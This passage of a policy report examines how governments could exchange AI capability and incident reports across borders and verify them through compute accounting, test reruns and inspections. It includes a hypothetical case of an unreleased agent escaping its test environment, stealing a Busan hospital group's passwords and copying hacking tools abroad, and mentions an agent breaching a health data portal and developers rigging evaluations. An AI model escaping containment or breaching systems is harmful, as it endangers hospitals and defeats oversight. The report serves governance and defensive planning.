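A single international form could not remove these differences, because each authority would still receive reports only of the events its own law covers. The Commission published a template for serious incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). An American company could use the same template to report to California, but it would have to leave it blank for many of the events that the Commission wants reported.

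Secrecy laws could cause a more direct conflict. The AI Office wants the full Model Report, but China's Data Security Law may prevent the Shanghai company from sending some of it to a foreign authority without permission. The Code's exception for national security laws would let the company redact those parts and still meet its commitments. If Beijing interpreted national security broadly, though, the AI Office could receive a report without most of the cyber results.

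American law could create similar gaps. If the Commerce Department extended its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models to detailed technical information, an American company might have to withhold some test results from the EU.

### Whether one authority may pass a report to another

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office could not forward the Shanghai company's Model Report to CAISI, even if an American official asked for it. It could more easily share its general conclusions, provided they did not reveal protected information.

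California's law lets the state share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. A report could therefore reach the US government without any clear way to get to authorities in the EU or South Korea. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no detailed procedure for sharing safety results abroad. Chinese authorities can answer a foreign request under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but they decide whether to do so.

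Developers have fewer restrictions on sharing their own reports. An American company could give CAISI the Model Report it had prepared for Brussels, as long as it left out anything covered by agreements with its outside testers. This would take almost no extra work, and the US government could ask for the report without a new law. The Shanghai company would still have to comply with China's secrecy rules.

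## Forms an international reporting arrangement could take

An American company that sends CAISI the report it wrote for the EU is already reporting across borders, if only informally. Governments could make this routine in six ways, ranging from a voluntary public questionnaire for companies to an international body that certifies whole countries. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest.

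| Form | Who reports what to whom | How binding it is | If a party stays silent | What the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common public template | Developers answer the same questions for the public | Voluntary, unless a country makes it law | The public sees that a report is missing | Nothing, or a statute to make it compulsory |
| Joint testing | Government institutes share methods and results with each other | Agreement between institutes | The others test without it | An agreement by CAISI, and developers' consent for unreleased models |
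| Confidential exchange | One regulator answers another's requests | Promise between regulators | The others can complain or exclude it | A federal agency that holds reports and may share them abroad |
| Mutual recognition | Developers report to one authority, and others accept the report | Binding once national laws provide for it | The others withdraw recognition and demand their own reports | A statute letting an agency accept foreign reports |
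| Incident notification | A government warns other governments that an incident may affect | Political promise or treaty | Affected countries learn late | An executive agreement or treaty, and a duty on developers to report |
| Declarations and certification | A government declares its developers, models and rules to an international body | Treaty with trade consequences | The country loses its certificate and some trade | A treaty or act of Congress, and power to restrict trade |

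Governments can combine these forms and use different ones with different countries. For example, the United States could recognise British reports while exchanging only incident warnings with China.

### A common public template

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers from any country can answer its questions, which cover seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true.

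The first 20 sets of answers appeared in April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part, along with several large Japanese companies, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. The companies wrote in their own words, mostly about general practices, so a reader can learn that two developers both test for cyberattack skills, but not whose latest model is better at breaking into a network.

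A template for capability disclosure would have to specify the test method as well as the question developers must answer. Unless it specified how many attempts a model gets and whether its refusals are turned off, readers could not compare two developers' scores.

The only consequence for a company that ignores the Hiroshima framework is that its name does not appear on a web page. Even without a treaty, governments could make the consequences stronger by buying AI products only from companies that had filed reports.

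### Joint testing by government institutes

A network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names.

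In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how far separate teams could produce comparable results. A second exercise, published in June 2025, compared two models' safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. A third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. These exercises have done more to improve testing methods than to warn about particular models. The first two used models with downloadable weights, so the institutes could obtain them without a developer's help.

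The British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to an early warning, since they published it four days before the planned release of the weights. Two governments with similar methods can produce a joint assessment quickly, but ten would take longer to agree on a text. It therefore makes sense for small groups to do urgent tests and for the whole network to set the methods.

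OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that democratic countries develop shared ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. It suggests that the network could eventually help governments assess whether others are applying agreed safeguards. OpenAI also wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently and, once CAISI has the staff, require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, because under it federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks.

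An institute that withholds its results faces no penalty. The other institutes lose little if the model is open-weight, because they can test it themselves, but they lose more if it is closed and the developer has given only one institute access.

### Confidential exchange between regulators

A fraudster can trade shares in New York through an account in Singapore, so securities regulators need each other's records. In 2002, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted a multilateral memorandum for exchanging them. About 130 regulators have signed it, including America's SEC and the China Securities Regulatory Commission. On request, a signatory supplies bank and brokerage records and identifies the people behind an account. The requesting regulator must keep the material confidential and use it only for agreed purposes. Requests rose from 56 in 2003 to more than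 3,000 in 2015.

IOSCO's memorandum is not a treaty, but a regulator can sign it only after other members have checked that national law gives the regulator the necessary powers. Many countries changed their laws so that their regulators could sign. IOSCO publishes the names of members that have not signed and can limit their role in the organisation.

A signatory can still refuse a request on grounds such as essential national interest. The Chinese regulator signed in 2007, yet by 2012 the SEC was complaining in a US court that it could not obtain a Chinese auditor's working papers this way. China allowed full inspections a decade later, when its companies faced delisting. An AI memorandum with China could fail in the same way if Beijing considered test results a state secret.

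No US federal agency regularly receives reports that it could exchange with foreign authorities. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI has a mandate to receive compulsory incident reports. Congress would have to give one agency that task, let it share confidential material abroad, and protect what foreign authorities sent in return. Without that protection, the EU's AI Office could not share anything confidential. Securities law already gives the SEC comparable powers and allows it to investigate on behalf of a foreign regulator.

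### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, a developer would report to one authority, and the others would accept that report instead of requiring their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators have similarly relied on each other's inspections of drug factories since November 2017, so a plant in Ireland doesn't normally need a separate American inspection. The FDA had to assess each EU country's inspectors before relying on them, and it finished the last of the 28 assessments in July 2019. An attempt in 1998 had stalled during these assessments.

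Sharing test results could save substantial specialist time in AI. Suppose a full set of biological tests takes 20 specialists a month, and five authorities each want a set. Testing separately would take 100 specialist-months. If one authority supervises the tests and the other four each spend two specialist-months reviewing the report, the total is 28.

Recognition requires rules of roughly equal strength. The EU would probably not accept a New York release report in place of a Model Report, because New York does not require samples of test answers or forecasts of future models. New York could more easily accept a Model Report, provided the developer also published the parts that state law requires to be public. California already lets its Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident reporting that is at least roughly equivalent to the state's, but has no such provision for foreign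 reports. A federal statute could authorise recognition for the whole country only if it also overrode the states' separate requirements.

International reporting does not require a world regulator. Mehta suggests that AI authorities could combine a shared reporting format with mutual recognition, following the model of banking, where the Basel Committee sets standards and national supervisors apply them. OpenAI also wants common standards that would let auditors work across jurisdictions. If a home authority stopped checking its developers, the others could suspend recognition and ask developers to report to them directly again, although they might not notice the lapse for some time.

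### Notification of incidents between states

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. It acknowledged the accident two days later, on the evening of the day that workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactive fallout.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The party must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, location and nature. It must then supply further details, such as the probable cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Each party keeps a contact point available.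 About 130 parties have joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. Japan notified the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but in 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread across Europe and no country reported a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility. The convention therefore helps governments that are willing to report by establishing whom to notify, but it cannot compel a government to report.

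An AI convention would have a harder task than one for nuclear accidents, because monitoring stations in other countries can detect radioactive fallout but not stolen passwords. It would also depend more on private companies. A government is likely to learn quickly that a reactor has exploded, but it may never learn that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory unless the law requires the developer to report it.

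#### What became of the US–China channel

The United States and China have been trying to arrange warnings of this kind for AI. At official talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

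The United States and China revived their talks in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. In May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue. According to Quartz (2026), Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside government control. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the first session took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in September.

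At that summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Neither government said when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger it, or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

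On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

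Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described a further understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

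The leaders therefore discussed AI by the November deadline, but it is less clear whether the dialogue held its promised session. The reports carried by AsiaOne and KJZZ describe neither a meeting of technical officials nor a working incident channel. As of early December, the two countries appear to have agreed to build the channel but not yet built it. Trump and Xi have another opportunity to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

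#### What would trigger a warning

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

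The same VOA article mentions an Australian announcement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover such a breach, but Chan's might not if nobody suffered serious harm. Triolo's broader trigger would warn defenders earlier but also produce many more alerts, some of them about harmless visits to badly protected websites.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research. A developer can report its own accident but often cannot report a criminal's use of its published weights, so the country under attack would usually have to start any exchange about the attack.

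Even a well-drafted trigger would need someone to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that, in both countries, the agencies that know most about testing models often lack political authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. A warning that reached only one group could go unread or be misunderstood. Each country should therefore name a technical duty officer and a senior official who can order a response, and test the communication line between them before an emergency.

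### Declarations and certification of countries

In the most demanding form, each government makes formal declarations to an international body. Each year, it might declare which companies had trained models above an agreed threshold, what rules those companies had to follow, and how it had enforced those rules. The body would then decide whether the country met a common standard.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. National regulators would still license and supervise developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods that contained, or depended on, AI from uncertified countries, so a government that ignored the standard would hurt its own exporters. Participating states could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries.

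The proposal draws on the organisations that oversee aviation, shipping and measures against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines. The United States runs a similar programme with direct commercial consequences. In May 2021, American regulators downgraded Mexico's rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. They restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its law and strengthened its aviation agency.

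The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. Such pressure can work even though the task force cannot fine governments.

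Aviation-style certification would be harder to apply to AI. American regulators know which aircraft come from Mexico, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a particular model to design a washing machine. Port inspections can't stop people from downloading open weights. The threat of losing advanced chips also has less force in China, because the United States already denies it the best ones. Offering to restore access might have more force, if Washington were willing to do so.

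The United States could join through a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate or through an ordinary act of Congress. Either way, Congress would have to authorise the trade restrictions and give a federal agency enough power over developers to ensure that American declarations are accurate. If inspectors found American rules too weak, the United States would have to change them or accept restrictions on its own companies.

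### What the United Nations can receive

The UN has no body that could run an international reporting arrangement today. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

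The panel can use published system cards, answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire and evaluations by government institutes. It cannot demand a company's unpublished results, and its yearly report would come too late to warn of an incident. The Dialogue, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, lets governments and others compare experience. A government could present a capability report there, but would be unlikely to want to reveal a new method of attack to all the members.

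These bodies could still help countries that have no testing institute. If the panel compared public reports from American and Chinese developers, a health ministry in a small country would not have to. A common template for those reports would help the panel make the comparison more than additional formal powers would.

### Why a state would join or refuse

The Trump administration prefers arrangements that it controls. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, even while discussing guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if the administration wants a bilateral agreement and objects only to a global authority. OpenAI also favours cooperation among democracies, so the United States is most likely to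 support joint testing with allies and a narrow incident channel with China.

China supports a central role for the UN. Its foreign ministry repeated that preference when it called AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and a year later it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A UN arrangement would give China more allies than it has in the G7, but it would not necessarily make China more willing to reveal test results.

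The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she calls it remarkable that the US and Chinese governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue while incidents multiplied. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China believes it can still catch up.

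The European Union belongs to the testing network and takes part in the Hiroshima process. It would have to change the least to join a stronger arrangement, because its AI Office already receives detailed reports. For the same reason, it would probably resist any agreement that made European officials accept less detailed American reports.

Whether a government sends incident warnings depends partly on what it expects in return. Suppose sending a warning costs a country $20 million in embarrassment and lost sales, and receiving one saves it $50 million. If silence would end the exchange, sending the warning is worthwhile when the country sees more than a 40% chance of receiving one later, since 40% of $50 million is $20 million. A country that expects no warnings in return will stay silent.

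The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents before any exchange of capability reports, partly because American developers usually reach dangerous capabilities first, so the United States would give China earlier information than it received. Incident reports would benefit both countries more equally, because an escaped AI agent from either could break into the other's hospital computer systems. The objection to sharing capability results is weaker where American companies already publish them.

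Countries without leading developers have the most to gain from international reporting, since they would have the least to disclose. Kenya could contribute tests in Kiswahili and reports of attacks on its own systems, though not test results from a frontier model. Large developers' home countries may refuse to join because they fear leaks, want to hide military work or suspect that a reporting duty will grow into a limit on development. Publishing in advance exactly which fields countries must report, and excluding military systems, would address some of those concerns.

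### A minimum capability report

A minimum report should be short enough for every developer to complete and specific enough for officials to use. Mehta's proposed format covers how a developer is using the model, evidence of its capabilities and the state of its security. The version below adds details that would make reports from different countries comparable.

| Field | What the developer states | Who sees it |
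|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, country and a contact available at all hours | Public, except the contact |
| Model | Version, types of input and output, base model and any teacher model | Public |
| Status | Internal use, planned release date, and whether the weights will be downloadable | Governments until release, then public |
| Compute | Training operations, rounded to one significant figure | Public |
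| Capability results | Scores on agreed cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy tests | Summary public; details to governments |
| Test conditions | Number of attempts, tools, time allowed, and whether refusals were off | Public |
| Testers | Hours worked, access to the model, and links to the developer | Public |
| Judgement | Which agreed danger thresholds the model has reached, and how confident the developer is | Public |
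| Safeguards | Protection of the weights, monitoring, and known ways round the refusals | Summary public; details to governments |
| Changes and omissions | What has changed since the last report, what the developer withheld and why | Public |

The report should leave out working exploits, laboratory protocols and model weights. A government can prepare hospitals for a new kind of attack without receiving the code used to carry it out.

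The field on testers needs care because hours of testing are not all equivalent. Mehta proposes multiplying each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. Full access to the model's internals would count as 1 and an ordinary customer's access as 0.2. If fully independent testers spent 100 hours with full access and 500 hours with ordinary access, the score would be 100 × 1 + 500 × 0.2 = 200 hours. Mehta calls the access factors placeholders, and a single total would not show what kind of testing was done. Governments would learn more if reports listed hours and access separately.

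Governments would also need a precise definition of a reportable capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) warns that vague definitions can lead companies afraid of liability to report too much and companies unsure of legal protection to report too little. A yearly revision, which Mehta recommends for his own format, would let governments replace tests that every new model passes. They could keep a few old questions for several years so that officials could compare models over time.

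### One incident, from San Francisco to Busan

Suppose that on Tuesday 9 March 2027, a company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased agent. The agent leaves its test environment, steals passwords from a hospital group in Busan, South Korea, and copies its hacking tools to a rented server in Guangzhou, China. Suppose also that all three countries require developers to report such events and have agreed on the deadlines below. Times are in UTC, which is nine hours behind Busan and eight behind Guangzhou.

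| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The company notices unexpected traffic, and stops the agent 20 minutes later |
| 16:00 | Staff identify the two foreign targets, which starts a two-hour deadline |
| 18:00 | The company alerts CAISI's duty officer |
| 19:00 | CAISI alerts the South Korean and Chinese contact points |
| 19:30 | The Korea Internet & Security Agency telephones the hospital group |
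| 21:00 | The hospital group finishes replacing the stolen passwords |
| 22:00 | China's deadline to acknowledge the alert; without a reply, the US embassy repeats it |
| Wednesday 18:00 | CAISI sends a general technical warning to all participating governments |
| Friday 16:00 | The company sends CAISI a full report |
| 8 May | Deadline for the final report |

The first alert gives the time, the affected addresses, the method of entry, what the agent took and whether any copy may still be running. It does not cover how the company trained the model. The hospital group needs the warning even though the company has stopped the agent, because someone else may have obtained the passwords.

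CAISI acts here as a coordinator, O'Brien and colleagues' term for a body that receives reports and passes the important ones to "defenders" who can respond. Its duty officer has an hour to decide who needs the alert. Mehta proposes that the coordinator consider how far the damage could spread, whether the company has confirmed a breach and whether other laboratories have seen something similar. If two other companies have reported the same escape method that week, CAISI should warn every developer without waiting until Wednesday.

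The hardest decision is when to share details of the software flaw that the agent used to enter the hospital's network. Chinese officials need the address of the Guangzhou server to remove the tools. If CAISI also explained the flaw before it was repaired, Chinese intelligence could exploit it against American hospitals. South Korea would have the same worry if the information came from China. CAISI could send the address immediately but wait to give every government the details of the flaw until the software's maker had a repair ready, unless someone was already using the flaw against Chinese hospitals. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected such sensitive information.

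New York's law might not require a report of this incident, because nobody was hurt. Even if it did, no law would oblige DIGIT to send the report to Busan.

If the company told nobody, the hospital group might still discover the intrusion on Thursday and tell the Korean agency, which would send the attacker's addresses to every contact point and ask for a reply within 24 hours. CAISI could ask American developers and cloud companies to search their records, but it would need legal power to make them answer. The addresses might belong to servers in several countries. A government that recognised its own military laboratory's work could reply that it had found nothing.

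## Checking whether another country's reports are true

In the Busan example, a government could protect its own military laboratory by replying that it had found nothing. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe the reply, as they would with every capability report from abroad.

The United States and China have not yet solved the problem of checking each other's reports. They have discussed AI incidents largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how their understanding on military AI will work.

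Suppose a company in Shanghai reports that it has one frontier model, that training took 6.9 × 10^25 operations, and that the model built working exploits for 3 of 40 browser flaws. Another country would have three things to check. *Completeness* means that the company left nothing out, such as a second model that only its own researchers use. *Accuracy* means that its statements are true. The model may, for example, have succeeded on 13 flaws instead of 3. *Test strength* means that the tests were able to detect the capability. If the evaluators gave the model one attempt per flaw and left its refusals on, an attacker might do far better than a score of 3 suggests, even if the company reported that score truthfully.

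Test strength is the hardest to establish because a failed test never proves that a model lacks a skill. Suppose a model fails n independent attempts at a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, the upper limit on its true success rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. That limit is 26% after 10 failures, and it takes about 300 failures to bring it down to 1%.

Even 300 attempts would not show what the model could do for an attacker who finds a better prompt or trains it further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects evaluators to use such methods too, but concedes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI model's capabilities. Governments can at best establish that the testers made a serious effort.

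### Comparing the report with public evidence

Officials can start by checking a country's reports against chip sales, building permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI has used these sources to catalogue large AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the catalogue locates 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Many of the unlocated chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, since the catalogue covers only the largest sites.

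A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every site below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

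These limits matter more for lower reporting thresholds. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 289 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Satellites therefore have a good chance of finding a single site that could reach it within a year. But 1,000 chips could match the pretraining of the Chinese model GLM-5 in about 197 days, and satellites would probably miss them. Lowering the threshold to cover today's Chinese models would make it much harder to confirm that a country had reported every model above it.

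A government could also hide a larger site, for example by putting it underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

### Repeating the tests on the released model

Anyone who has a model's weights can rerun the developer's tests, as CAISI did when it corrected Chinese companies' claims about their 2026 models. The testers need to use the same tools, time limits and number of attempts, or their score may differ from the developer's even if the developer reported honestly.

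Chance also produces differences. Suppose the company and the testers each draw 40 tasks from the same large pool, and the model succeeds on 30% of the company's tasks and 40% of the testers'. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 11 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is no evidence of dishonesty. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and chance would be unlikely to produce the same gap.

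A closed model is harder to check because testers must send their questions to the developer's servers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest developer might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and rig the results. It could, for example, use a weaker model to answer them. Even when the results aren't rigged, they may not show why a model is dangerous, since outsiders can't easily tell whether its safeguards never worked or someone removed them through further training.

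Repeating the tests can still reveal a weak evaluation. If the testers switch off the Shanghai model's refusals and allow ten attempts per flaw, its score might rise from 3 to 13. The company's original figure may have been accurate, but its test would have understated what the model can do. The testers would have to publish their conditions too, so that the company could challenge their result.

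### Letting inspectors into the laboratory

Inspectors inside a laboratory could test unreleased models, read the original test records and question the staff who ran the tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties: making sure the inspectors test the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that work.

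Inspectors can check that the model they test is the one on the company's servers by computing a short digital fingerprint from each model's file of weights and comparing the two. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The inspectors would have to compute both fingerprints themselves, because a dishonest company could give them the same number twice.

Confidential computing could protect the secrets. A chip with special features runs a program that both sides have approved, using data that each side has encrypted, so the inspectors don't see the model's weights and the company doesn't see the test questions. AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. That risk is tolerable between a British institute and an American company, but much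 more serious between the United States and China.

Inspectors could also look for models the company did not report, using interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. If 200 employees know about a hidden model and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the inspectors, the probability that at least one does is about 87%. In practice, a government could choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked, so the chances would be lower and not independent.

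American companies already let government institutes test some models before release, but no international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter foreign AI laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine on-site inspectors with automated monitoring and allow less physical access at sensitive sites. A government might be least willing to admit inspectors to its military laboratories, which other governments might most want inspected.

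The inspecting agency also needs enough money and staff. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million. They doubt that any US agency has enough computing power to run its own tests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, finds that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating companies' claims. A US promise to inspect foreign reports would be hard to take seriously if US agencies lacked the staff to check domestic ones.

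### Accounting for chips and electricity

An inspector can estimate the computing used in a training run without seeing the model:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose the Shanghai company used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it takes about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, the figure in the company's report. At that rate, the company would pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days.

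The answer changes in proportion to each estimate:

| Chips | Utilisation | Operations in 100 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40% | 6.9 × 10^25 | 145 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 193 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 8.6 × 10^25 | 116 |
| 16,000 | 40% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 181 |
| 25,000 | 40% | 8.6 × 10^25 | 116 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 1.08 × 10^26 | 93 |

Suppose an inspector assumes that a 100-day run used 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and concludes that it stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations. That conclusion is still correct if the site really had 25,000 chips or reached 50% utilisation, but if both were true, the run passed the threshold. If the company publishes the model's weights, officials can compare the inspector's result with an estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens.

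#### What electricity adds

Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of chips. At about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, 20,000 chips would use 48 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. A bill for 60 gigawatt-hours could mean that the site had 25,000 chips, or that its cooling system was inefficient.

The total on a datacentre's electricity bill does not show whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, but the pattern of power use might. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter outside the operator's control could detect large training runs from the regular rise and fall in their power use, though this was tested only on simulated data.

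#### Accounting for every chip-hour

A fuller check would account for everything the chips did. Over 200 days, the company's 20,000 chips provide 96 million chip-hours. The reported training run, which used every chip for 100 days, accounts for 48 million. If the company attributes another 36 million to serving customers and 10 million to experiments, 2 million remain unexplained, about 2% of the total. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, those hours would supply 2.9 × 10^24 operations, almost enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A discrepancy this small could therefore hide a model that governments would want to know about, though not a training run of 10^26 operations.

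Inspectors would also need to confirm that the declared training took place. Scher and Thiergart describe repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for each and compare the results with the saved copies. If the company had falsified 5% of 1,000 intervals, checking 60 would give the inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval.

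Repeating those 60 intervals would require 6% of the original computing, or about 4.1 × 10^24 operations. A trusted data centre with 1,000 chips would need about four months. Governments might accept a smaller sample, but would then catch fewer false accounts. They would also have to agree on who built the data centre and supplied its chips, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method would not detect an undeclared data centre.

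Even perfect accounting might not produce the number the law requires. Casper and colleagues recommend excluding computing used only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies are not discouraged from doing it. But this work still uses chip time and electricity. Casper and colleagues would therefore have developers justify each estimate and exclusion in itemised reports that auditors could check.

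#### Why training compute does not measure capability

Two companies could each use 6.9 × 10^25 operations for training and produce models with very different skills. One might use better data or a more efficient training method, or focus on computer security while the other focused on translation. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index with far less estimated compute. After pretraining, a company could also use 1% more compute to train its model to find software flaws. That would barely change the total but might make the model much better at attacking a bank.

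Compute accounting can show that a report is false or that a large model was left out, but it cannot show that a low score on a cyberattack test is correct.

### What each check can settle

The table shows what governments could learn with the methods available or proposed in late 2026.

| Check | Completeness | Accuracy | Test strength | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Can reveal large undeclared sites, but not rule out hidden ones | Can contradict claims about chips and compute | Little | In use |
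| Repeating tests | Nothing about unreleased models | Good for downloadable models, weaker for closed ones | Can expose a weak test | In use |
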